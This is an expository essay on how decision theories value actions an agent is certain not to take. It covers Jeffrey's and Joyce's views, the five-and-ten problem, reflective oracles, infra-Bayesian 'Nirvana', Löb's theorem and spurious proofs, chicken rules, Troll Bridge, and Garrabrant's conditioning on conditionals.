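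Jeffrey's note appeared in the same journal issue as Spohn's article. According to Joyce, Jeffrey distinguishes the agent's values before it decides, V, from its values afterwards, V_A. The status quo is worth 5.6 according to V and 9 according to V_A, so the agent can still regard itself as 3.4 better off for having settled on the ten. Schwarz derives from Jeffrey's account that learning that A is true doesn't change the value of A, as long as the agent's basic values stay the same. The ten is therefore worth 9 both before and after the decision, while the value of the status quo rises to 9.

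An agent that decides to do something may still be uncertain that it will. In the 1983 edition of Jeffrey's book, which Ledwig quotes in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, an agent may decide only to try to make something true. Trying raises the probability of success, perhaps very close to 1, but an archer who decides to aim for the bullseye still gives missing a positive probability. However, the archer may be certain of making the attempt, and then "doesn't try" has probability zero. The problem doesn't arise while an agent is uncertain of both its success and its attempt.

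Jeffrey later treated deliberation as a gradual process. In the chapter *Decision*, he evaluates actions using the probabilities the agent has before deciding. During deliberation the probability of one action rises towards 1, while in ordinary problems the probabilities of outcomes given each action stay fixed. His paper *Probability Kinematics and Causality* describes the same pattern. For example, the agent's credence in taking the ten may rise from 0.2 to 0.99, but the probability that the bill is genuine stays at 0.9 given that it takes the ten and 0.95 given that it takes the five.

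That covers every stage except the last, when the rejected choice gets probability zero. Jeffrey considers Newcomb's puzzle with a predictor that is certain to be right. As long as the agent gives each choice positive probability, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. In a note about the moment of decision, Jeffrey concedes that ratios of probabilities no longer determine the value of the rejected choice, and says only that continuity suggests that value stays the same. In another note, about a gene that might promote both smoking and lung cancer, Jeffrey keeps the probability of cancer given the gene at 0.2 even when the gene has probability zero, and denies that the product rule defines that conditional probability. If the same is true of actions, the agent can keep its value for the five, but only because Jeffrey no longer treats the ratio formula as a definition.

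### Ranking the rejected options

Joyce accepts Jeffrey's distinction between values before and after a decision, but finds that it leaves the agent with no current ranking of the actions it rejected. If a one-dollar bill that is certain to be genuine is added to the table, the agent values the ten at 9, the five at 4.75 and the one at 1 before deciding. Once it is certain that it will take the ten, taking either of the other bills has probability zero. It can say that the ten is better than the alternatives, but it can no longer say that the five is better than the one, except as a report of what it used to think.

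People often make such comparisons when they justify a choice. Someone may explain that she chose A because it was better than B, which was itself better than C. Joyce wants this explanation to express the speaker's present opinion, even though she is now sure that she will do neither B nor C. Jeffrey's convention of giving the undefined cases a value of 0 makes B and C equal. It can also rank rejected actions above the chosen one. If an agent must pay a fine of $5, $10 or $20, and values each at minus its cost, the convention gives the rejected fines a higher value than the chosen fine.

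In *Game Networks*, La Mura (2000) finds the same difficulty in game theory. If we treat every action except the player's favorite as impossible, all the others must be equally good, so a player can never strictly rank three actions. This also makes it hard to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player could cooperate but does better by defecting, from a game in which the players have no choice. La Mura instead treats the inferior actions as possible events of probability zero. Both La Mura and Joyce then need conditional probabilities that do not come from the ratio formula.

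Jeffrey could answer Joyce by letting the agent consult its earlier probabilities. Suppose the agent has settled on the ten and then learns that the five on the table is a forgery. It should now rank the one above the five. But its old values still put the five at 4.75, and its new probabilities give neither the one nor the five a value. The agent could instead update its old probabilities on the news about the forgery without also updating on its decision. The five would then be worth 0 and the one would be worth 1.

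This method can work for an agent that was once undecided, though it ranks actions by credences the agent no longer holds. It fails for an agent that was never in doubt, because that agent has no earlier set of probabilities to go back to. For example, the person offered the donut may have given the torture probability zero from the moment she heard the offer, and an agent that can read its own code may have known its choice from the start.

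### The general result

If an agent has two or more options and is certain which one it will take, the ratio formula leaves the evidential expected utility of every other option undefined.

To prove this, let the options be A₁ to Aₙ, where n is at least 2 and the agent will take exactly one of them. Their probabilities add to 1, so if one option has probability 1, all the others have probability 0. Let B be one of the others. As with the two bills, the ratio formula gives 0 / 0 for the probability of any state given B, so V(B) is undefined, and only the option that the agent is certain to take has a value.

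The proof doesn't depend on the utilities of the outcomes or on how the agent became certain. Some values can be undefined even if the agent isn't certain which action it will take. An agent that is undecided between the five and the ten, but sure that it won't take the one, has no defined value for taking the one. Every option has a defined value only if each has positive probability, a condition known as *full support*.

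The result is stronger for an agent that knows its own values and is certain that it will follow EDT. Suppose all its options have values and one is worse than another. The agent is certain that it won't take the worse option, so that option has probability zero and therefore has no value, which contradicts the supposition. All the options can have values only if they are equally good. Such an agent can't compare a five-dollar bill with a ten, though it can compare two fives, since it may be undecided between them. To compare the five with the ten using the ratio formula, it must either be unsure of their values while it deliberates or allow some chance that it won't take the ten.

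## The five-and-ten problem and self-confirming bad choices

An agent with no defined value for the ten still has to pick up one of the bills. If the agent is a program, it will probably use some number in place of the missing value. For example, the code might return 0 when it divides by zero, or reuse a figure from an earlier calculation.

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes how this can lead to a bad choice. An EDT agent in a deterministic world knows its own source code and must choose between the two bills, both certainly genuine this time. Its model of the world gives probability 1 to its taking the five, so the value it calculates for taking the ten is meaningless. Depending on what the rest of the program does with that value, the agent may take the five, which makes its model correct. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute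 had often discussed this *five-and-ten problem*.

Experience won't correct the agent. It expected to take the five and gain $5, and it did. It never takes the ten, so it never tests its low estimate of the payoff conditional on taking it. It has also followed EDT exactly, and its unconditional credences are coherent and accurate.

The value used in place of the undefined conditional expectation may even look reasonable. An agent that is sure it chooses well might think it would take the ten only if it had found something wrong with the five. Or it might think that any agent taking the ten must have malfunctioned, and that malfunctioning agents tend to lose their money. Both assumptions are consistent with its unconditional credences.

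Repeating the choice doesn't necessarily help. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same error in a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. Suppose one trader has most of the money and bets that the better action would turn out badly. The agent avoids that action, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. The other traders are too poor to change the estimate much.

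### Choosing a default value

Suppose the agent's program gives every null action the same value, d. Let q be the agent's credence that it will take the ten. The agent takes whichever bill has the higher value, and a belief about its choice is *self-consistent* if acting on the belief makes it accurate. There are three cases:

- If q is 0, the five is worth 5 and the ten is worth d. The agent takes the five if d is below 5 and the ten if d is above 5.
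- If q is 1, the ten is worth 10 and the five is worth d. The agent takes the ten if d is below 10 and the five if d is above 10.
- If q is between 0 and 1, both values are defined, and they are 5 and 10 whatever q is. The agent is bound to take the ten, so its uncertainty was mistaken.

When d is exactly 5 or exactly 10, one of the first two cases is a tie, and the agent's belief is self-consistent if it breaks the tie in favor of the bill it expected to take. The results are:

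| Default value d | Certain of the five | Certain of the ten | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | Self-consistent | Self-consistent | Not self-consistent |
| Above 5, up to 10 | Not self-consistent | Self-consistent | Not self-consistent |
| Above 10 | Not self-consistent | Not self-consistent | Not self-consistent |

If the default is low, an agent that is certain it will take the five does take it, so the bad choice confirms itself. If the default is above 10, an agent that is certain it will take one option takes the other, so its belief is always false.

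Only a default in the middle row guarantees the right choice, and finding one requires knowing something about the answer. With more than two actions, an agent can consistently be certain of taking any action worth at least d. For only the best action to qualify, d must be above the value of the second-best action and no higher than the value of the best. If the bills were worth $9.99 and $10, d would have to fall within a one-cent range.

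The program could also use a different default for each bill. Certainty that the agent takes the five is then self-consistent as long as the ten's default is at most 5, and certainty that it takes the ten is self-consistent as long as the five's default is at most 10. If the ten's default is 0 and the five's is 20, the only self-consistent belief is that the agent takes the five.

Jeffrey's convention of giving undefined cases a value of 0 falls in the top row of the table, so it allows both choices. But this depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding the same amount to every utility should make no difference to a choice, just as temperatures can be measured from any starting point. With a fixed default of 0, it does make a difference:

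| Utility measured as | Five | Ten | Self-consistent beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars gained | 5 | 10 | Certain of the five, certain of the ten |
| Dollars above or below $7 | −2 | 3 | Certain of the ten |
| Dollars above or below $20 | −15 | −10 | None |

The case of the agent that had to pay one of three fines matches the last row, because all its actions are worth less than 0. The agent could instead set the zero point of its utility scale at the value it currently expects to receive. The action it is certain to take and all its null actions would then be worth 0, so it would be indifferent between them. The convention causes trouble only when an agent uses it to choose an action. It does no harm when Jeffrey averages the values of actions to get the value of the status quo, because null actions have no weight in that average.

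### Reflective oracles

So far we have checked whether a given belief is accurate, but an ideal reasoner would have to find an accurate belief for itself. Taylor points out that an EDT agent with a complete model of the world must work through every possible world, and each of those worlds contains a copy of the agent doing the same thing. Without some way to settle on a consistent answer, the calculation never ends.

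Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, study this kind of loop. Their main example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. They can't both predict each other, because the loser would then have chosen differently. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, neither program ever finishes.

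Their solution is an imaginary device, a *reflective oracle*, that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A question consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a threshold p. The oracle

- answers 1 if M outputs 1 with a probability above p,
- answers 0 if that probability is below p, and
- may give either answer, at random if necessary, if the probability is exactly p.

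The third rule prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above or below 0.5 (1 for above, 0 for below), then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 more than half the time, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered 0. The reverse case fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 exactly half the time, the program does too, which puts its probability at the threshold, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

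Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once. The proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For a rule that assigns a set of points to each point, the theorem gives conditions under which there is a *fixed point*, a point that belongs to its own set. Here each point is a complete description of how the oracle might behave, and its set contains the behaviors that would be correct if the oracle behaved that way. One condition is that each set be convex, meaning that it includes everything between any two of its members. Allowing random answers at the threshold makes the sets meet this condition, because every probability from 0 to 1 is then allowed.

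The 2015 paper uses these oracles to build agents that follow CDT. In one example, an agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. Let the utilities be 1 and 0.75. The agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375.

This is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20. The agent calculates each action's utility by inserting that action into its model of the world, so the utilities don't depend on how likely the agent is to take either action.

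An EDT agent has to condition on its actions instead. Taylor suspected that the most natural way to put conditional questions to a reflective oracle would leave the answers arbitrary when the condition has probability zero, but had not checked. A simple construction supports this. Give the ten a utility of 1 and the five a utility of 0.5, and let E be a program that does the following:

1. It simulates the agent's choice again and again until the agent takes the ten, and records the utility.
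2. It does the same until the agent takes the five.
3. It outputs 1 with probability (first utility − second utility + 1) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above or below 1/2. It takes the ten if the answer is 1 and the five if the answer is 0.

Suppose the agent has some chance of taking each bill. E then finishes both searches and outputs 1 with probability 0.75. The oracle must always answer 1, so the agent always takes the ten, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose the agent never takes the ten. The first search never ends, and the oracle's rules apply only to programs that finish with probability 1. The oracle may therefore always answer 0, in which case the agent always takes the five. If the agent never takes the five, the second search never ends, and the oracle may always answer 1.

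There are therefore two fixed points, as Taylor describes. The agent always takes the ten in one and always takes the five in the other. In both, it may expect something bad to happen if it takes the other option. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favor either fixed point.

It is normal for reflective oracles to allow more than one outcome. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that their CDT agents play a Nash equilibrium in a game, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own choice. They also prove that for each equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. But taking the five is not a Nash equilibrium, because the agent is the only player and could do better by changing its choice.

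In a comment on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, one reader suggests making the agent take the ten whenever its model assigns that action probability zero. The model could then never be correct in ruling out the ten. The reader had proof-searching agents in mind, and someone warns in a reply that the rule risks a liar paradox in models like reflective oracles. An agent that takes an action exactly when the action has probability zero can have no accurate belief about that probability.

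A reflective oracle avoids the paradox, but it also defeats the safeguard. To find out whether the ten has probability zero, the agent would have to ask the oracle whether that probability is above a threshold of 0. If the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may still answer yes. If it does, the agent compares the bills, gets an arbitrary answer and takes the five.

### Infinite reward for impossible actions

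According to the table of defaults, an infinite value for null actions would leave the agent with no self-consistent belief. Yet infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses an infinite reward for a similar purpose. *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* explains simply how it works.

A standard Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. It evaluates each action by the lowest expected utility the action has under any distribution in the set, and chooses the action for which this value is highest.

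Take Newcomb's puzzle with $1 in the open box and either $100 or nothing in the closed one. The hypothesis has one member for each prediction. If the agent does something other than what was predicted, it receives an infinite reward, which the theory calls *Nirvana*:

| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 100 | Infinite | 100 |
| Takes both | Infinite | 1 | 1 |

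The predictor is assumed to be infallible, so the cells with infinite rewards represent impossible situations. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so these cells have no effect, and the agent takes one box.

The same method works for the two bills. In one member of the set, the agent's code takes the five, and in the other it takes the ten. Taking the five is worth 5 under the first and infinity under the second, so its worst case is 5. The worst case for taking the ten is 10, so the agent takes the ten. Any reward above 5 would lead to the same choice as an infinite one. Unlike d, the reward has no upper limit, because each action is also evaluated under the member in which the code takes it, and the action's true value there limits its worst case.

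An agent that averaged over the two members couldn't use this method. If it gave both of them positive probability, both bills would have infinite expected utility, so it couldn't compare them. If it gave one of them probability 1, its case would be the one in the bottom row of the table of defaults. An agent that looked at the best case would also rate both bills as infinitely good, so it would need an infinite penalty for impossible actions instead.

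One reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* objects that the method is just EDT with zero credence in wrong predictions. The reply is that the two agree on Newcomb's puzzle but differ on other problems. They also differ on the five-and-ten problem, because an EDT agent with zero credence in wrong predictions still has to condition on taking each bill, and so needs positive credence in both actions, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need any credence about what it will do.

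Probabilities of zero can still cause trouble. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $100 in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1 behind on seeing the $100. If the agent would leave the $1 behind but the predictor expects it to take both boxes, the second box is empty. The agent never sees the $100, so it can't prove the prediction wrong, and it receives $1 instead of an infinite reward. The worst case for this policy is therefore $1, the same as for always taking both boxes. If the second box had even a 1% chance of being filled by accident, the agent would have a 1% chance of contradicting the prediction, which would make its expected reward infinite and remove the case from consideration.

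*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* achieves a similar result without infinite numbers. It measures losses on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. If an action contradicts the prediction, the process stops, and the probability of that branch disappears from the total instead of moving to another outcome. The branch therefore adds nothing to the expected loss, so impossible actions are still treated as favorably as the scale allows. In Newcomb's puzzle, taking one box has a worst-case loss of 0 and taking both has a worst-case loss of 1.

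An agent may not need such a device if it can give the predictor its policy directly. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tests a range of policies in its model of Newcomb's puzzle. For each policy, the model calculates how often the predictor will expect the agent to take one box. The open box contains $1, and the closed box contains $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking one box yields 10α on average, and always taking both yields 11 − 10α. Taking one box is therefore better when α is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent chose the better policy both above and below that threshold.

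Worst-case evaluation can also do badly in ordinary problems, which makes it a drastic fix for an agent whose only difficulty is valuing a ten-dollar bill. Aryal and colleagues tested it on a choice between two levers, one of which gave a reward more often. In risky worlds, that lever could also cause a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best possible policy was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that wrongly thought only 1% were risky. But when 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

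### Why the bad fixed point is unstable

Taylor's own solution starts from the observation that the bad fixed point is "extremely unstable". The agent values the ten at d when q is 0, but if q is positive, even one in a trillion, it values the ten at 10 and takes it. The good fixed point is stable, since an agent that is 99.9% sure it will take the ten values the bills at 5 and 10 and still takes the ten.

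But an agent at the bad fixed point won't leave it just by learning more. Suppose that it observes some evidence E, to which it had given positive probability. Its new credence in taking the ten is

P(ten given E) = P(ten and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

Conditioning on evidence cannot raise a probability from zero, so the small positive probability must come from somewhere else, such as a real chance that the agent will make a mistake. With Taylor's conditional oracles, it comes from a stricter definition of a fixed point, which uses nearby beliefs that give every possible set of oracle answers a positive probability.

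## Replacing the conditional probability with an if-then sentence

An agent could also avoid dividing by zero by replacing the probability that the bill is genuine, given that the agent takes the ten, with the probability of the sentence "if I take the ten, the bill is genuine". This is close to how people talk about their choices. *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* quotes the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who assume that someone weighing a major decision asks, for each act, what would happen if they did it. An if-then sentence can have a probability even when its if-part has probability zero, but the agent needs to know when the sentence is true.

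### The material conditional

The simplest rule comes from elementary logic. The *material conditional* "if A then X" is false when A is true and X is false, and true in every other case. Its probability is therefore

P(if A then X) = 1 − P(A and not X),

which always has a value. In the first table of credences, the agent gives a probability of 0.02 to taking the ten and getting a counterfeit. "If the agent takes the ten, the bill is genuine" therefore has a probability of 0.98, although the conditional probability is only 0.9. The sentence gets the extra probability from the cases in which the agent takes the five, because it is true in all of them:

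P(if A then X) = P(not A) + P(A) × P(X given A) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98.

The less likely an action is, the more probable every material conditional with that action as its "if" clause becomes. If the agent's credence in taking the ten falls to 0.01, "if it takes the ten, the bill is genuine" has a probability of 0.999 and "if it takes the ten, the bill is counterfeit" has a probability of 0.991. At zero, both have probability 1, and so do "if it takes the ten, it gains a million dollars", "if it takes the ten, it loses a million dollars" and "if it takes the ten, the bill is both genuine and counterfeit". The material conditional therefore supports every value for the null action equally, so it can't supply the value that the ratio formula left undefined.

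The same problem arises with sentences such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* credits W. V. Quine with pointing out in 1950 that all such counterfactual sentences would be true if they were material conditionals, because their if-parts are false. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* therefore uses a counterfactual if-then in its instructions to players. A player should keep her strategy if she believes the sentence "if I switched to another strategy, I would do no better". If this sentence were a material conditional, a player who was certain of her strategy would automatically believe it, because she would be certain that she was not switching, and so she would keep any strategy she had.

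For an action that the agent hasn't ruled out, certainty about the material conditional is as informative as the conditional probability. If A has positive probability and the agent is certain that "if A then X", then P(A and not X) is zero, so P(X given A) is 1. Some researchers have designed agents that rely on this and get their certainty from proofs.

### Agents that act on proofs

Vladimir Slepnev published a precise model of such an agent in 2011, and *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes and analyzes it. The agent and its world are deterministic programs, and the agent has the source code of both. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes action a, the payoff is u". The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough for reasoning about programs. Once the agent has proved such a sentence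 for every action, it takes the action with the highest payoff.

The model is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a policy for responding to observations without first updating on what it has observed. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* shows why using proofs is attractive. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The algorithm goes through the payoffs from best to worst, looking for an action that provably leads to each one. Neither action provably leads to 3, because the copies always act alike. Cooperating provably leads to 2, so the agent cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because a proof about the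 payoff already accounts for them.

The method can fail on a much easier problem. In Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent facing the five-and-ten problem looks for a proof of any sentence of the form "if the agent takes the five it gets x, and if it takes the ten it gets y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the five if it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, and takes the ten if it finds none in the time available. Given enough time, it always finds such a proof and takes the five.

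The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect a trustworthy proof system to be able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every sentence P. According to Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for sentences that it can also prove outright. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable",

if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out a famous special case, in which P is a contradiction. Then "if P is provable, then P is true" means that the system can't prove a contradiction, i.e. that it is consistent. A system that can prove its own consistency can therefore prove a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

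For the agent with the two bills, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent then finds a proof, if it searches for long enough.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
4. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the ten, so the second half is a material conditional with a false if-part, and is true as well.
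5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the source code of the agent and its world, so Peano arithmetic can prove this too.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Peano arithmetic has not proved anything false. It also proves that the agent gets 10 if it takes the ten. Together, the two sentences about the ten imply that the agent doesn't take it, which is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a *spurious proof*. This result is worse than with an EDT agent that has a low default value for null actions. That agent could consistently be certain of taking either bill, but by Löb's theorem this one must take the five.

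The same kind of argument can also lead to good results. *Math for AI safety* describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, a proof that both cooperate would lead each to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem their cooperation is provable, and they cooperate. A bounded form of the theorem gives the same result for programs that search only for proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough.

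Another response is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from three standard principles about knowledge or belief, together with self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid the theorem. But even without Löb's theorem, the material conditional would still let an agent that reads its own code and sees that it takes the five infer "if I take the ten, I get 0".

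### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten when it doesn't. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about its payoffs and take the better action. Its choice would then depend on which proofs it found first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because "if it takes the five it gets 5" and "if it takes the ten it gets 10" follow almost immediately from the world's code.

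Replacing the conditional probability with an if-then sentence doesn't work in general. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A separate program gives the agent a proof, which the agent checks. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action it recommends. The program looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that other actions yield at most 5. If such a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. This spurious proof may even be shorter than a proof that another action yields 10. If the world runs a long calculation before giving the 10, the proof for the other action must work through that calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it because the agent never reaches it.

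Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly how the order matters for a simple class of agents. The agent has an ordered list of possible payoffs for each action, and it records the first payoff on the list that it can prove for that action. To do this it uses a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given sentence is provable. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, or the ten if there is a tie. The agent takes the five if the first payoff on the ten's list is below both 5 and the first payoff on the five's list. Otherwise it takes the ten.

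For example, suppose the ten's list starts with 0 and the five's list starts with 5. If Peano arithmetic could prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, it could prove any payoff for the ten. The agent would then record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it would not take the ten. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the ten. If the ten's list starts with 10 instead, the agent would record 10 for the ten under the same supposition, and this argument for taking the five fails.

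### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Slepnev's model contains a safeguard, usually called *playing chicken with the universe*, that Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov. Before the agent looks for payoffs, it checks for each action whether it can prove that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately.

If there were a proof that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would find it and take the ten, making the proof's conclusion false. So there can be no such proof if the proof system is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. For the first action the agent checks, consistency is enough, because given such a proof, the system could also trace the agent's program and prove that the agent takes the action, which would be a contradiction. The rule therefore never has to take effect, since including it in the program is enough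 to prevent the system from proving in advance that the agent won't take an action.

The agent can now trust its if-then sentences about the two bills. It can prove that the ten pays 10. If it could also prove that the ten pays 0, it could combine the two sentences to prove that it doesn't take the ten, and no proof of that exists. Each bill therefore has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes the ten. Someone who assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound can predict this choice, but the agent can't, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own soundness.

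An agent can get the same protection by starting every list with the highest possible payoff. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it would record the highest payoff for that action, and would then take an action with that recorded payoff. If the proof system is sound, the agent can't have proved that it wouldn't take this action, so the action must really lead to the highest payoff. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm works this way, trying the best payoffs first. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for this class of agents, no other search order guarantees the best action whatever the actual payoffs are.

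This resembles giving null actions a default value above 10, which left an EDT agent with no self-consistent belief about its choice. The proof-based agent is just as optimistic about actions it can rule out, but it can avoid the paradox because a proof system can leave some sentences undecided, including those about what the agent will choose.

The protection works only when an agent is examining its own program. Soares and Fallenstein apply their algorithm to a program that always chooses Low, when High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. The algorithm can prove that this program doesn't choose Medium, so it can also prove "if it chooses Medium, it gets 3". If it checks Medium before High, it wrongly identifies Medium as the best action. Its designers wanted a general definition of the best available action, and the algorithm is unreliable for that purpose.

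Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying even where it works, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

The agent is also limited to payoffs it can prove, so it could not choose between the original two bills, either of which might be counterfeit. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein consider replacing the proofs with expected utilities conditional on the agent's output, but then any output the program doesn't produce has probability zero again. The obvious counterpart of Nesov's rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may guarantee each action only an *infinitesimal* probability, which is above zero but smaller than every positive real number.

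### Troll Bridge

Even when no action is ruled out, a provable if-then sentence can be a bad guide to what an action would lead to. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that doing so yields 10.

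Suppose the agent takes action 1. It must then have proved that action 1 pays 10. This proof can be checked in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the payoff is 0. This argument can itself be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". Yet Peano arithmetic is in fact consistent, and intuitively the agent would have received 10. Preferring the if-then sentence with the shortest proof doesn't help, because there is no proof that action 1 pays 10.

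*Troll Bridge* turns this kind of problem into a story and extends it to agents with credences. It attributes the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or take a worse route, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent gives probability zero to anything that it can refute, and follows these instructions:

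- If crossing has probability zero, cross.
- If not crossing has probability zero, don't cross.
- Otherwise, choose the action with the higher expected utility, and don't cross if there is a tie.

The troll counts the first instruction as a bad reason. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses. Expected utility can't be the reason it crossed, since −10 is less than 0. It must have followed the first instruction, so the troll blows up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing leads to −10. The agent gives crossing an expected utility of −10 and stays off the bridge, although crossing would have been safe.

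Even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would refuse to cross and forgo the possible gain of 10, because it is certain of the explosion. It gives crossing a positive probability, so the ratio formula applies, but all of that probability goes to cases in which it crosses because of the rule.

One reader of *Troll Bridge* defends this kind of reasoning for the version with proofs. The reader argues that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means that its logic is inconsistent and the bridge will explode. The reply compares the agent's decision to choosing a move in chess, where a player should work out what a move leads to without first assuming that only a madman would make it. Otherwise the player may avoid the move only because it looks mad, and it may look mad only because the player avoids it. The reply is convincing for the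 agent with credences, which should be able to accept a small risk that its logic is inconsistent. An agent that acts only on proofs has a better reason to stay off the bridge, since it can't prove that crossing is safe.

Dropping the rule would bring back the ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than troll bridges. Both problems arise because the agent evaluates an action by adding "I take this action" to what it knows, as EDT does, and can then draw conclusions about why it would take the action as well as what the action would cause.

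### Conditioning on a policy

An updateless agent avoids updating on its observation o, but it still has to evaluate taking action a in response to o. In *Conditioning on Conditionals*, Garrabrant (2017) proposes that the agent condition its credences on the if-then sentence "if I observe o, I do a".

Suppose the agent will see a red or a green card before it chooses a bill, and that all four combinations of card and bill are equally likely. To evaluate taking the ten on seeing red, it could condition on the material conditional "if the card is red, the agent takes the ten". This rules out a red card with the other bill and leaves the other three combinations equally likely, so the probability of a red card falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Garrabrant objects that choosing an action shouldn't change the probability of the observation.

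Garrabrant's preferred method uses *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a number x below 1, the agent finds the distribution closest to its original one in which it takes the ten with probability x given a red card. It then lets x approach 1. The results are:

| | Original credence | Material conditional | Garrabrant's method |
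|---|---|---|---|
| Red card, takes the ten | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Red card, takes the five | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Green card, takes the ten | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Green card, takes the five | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

An if-then sentence of this form can have positive probability even when the action has probability zero. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the five if the card is red. "If the card is red, the agent takes the ten" is true whenever the card is green, so it has probability 1/2, and the agent can condition on it with the ratio formula.

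But the result does not reflect the value of taking the ten on seeing red. Conditioning on the material conditional makes the agent certain that the card is green. On green it is equally likely to take either genuine bill, so it expects 7.5. The corresponding sentence about the five has probability 1, so conditioning on it leaves the agent's expectation at 6.25. The agent therefore prefers to take the ten on seeing red, but it would have the same preference if doing so cost it a million dollars. If the agent is certain that the card is red, the material conditional has probability zero, and the original problem returns.

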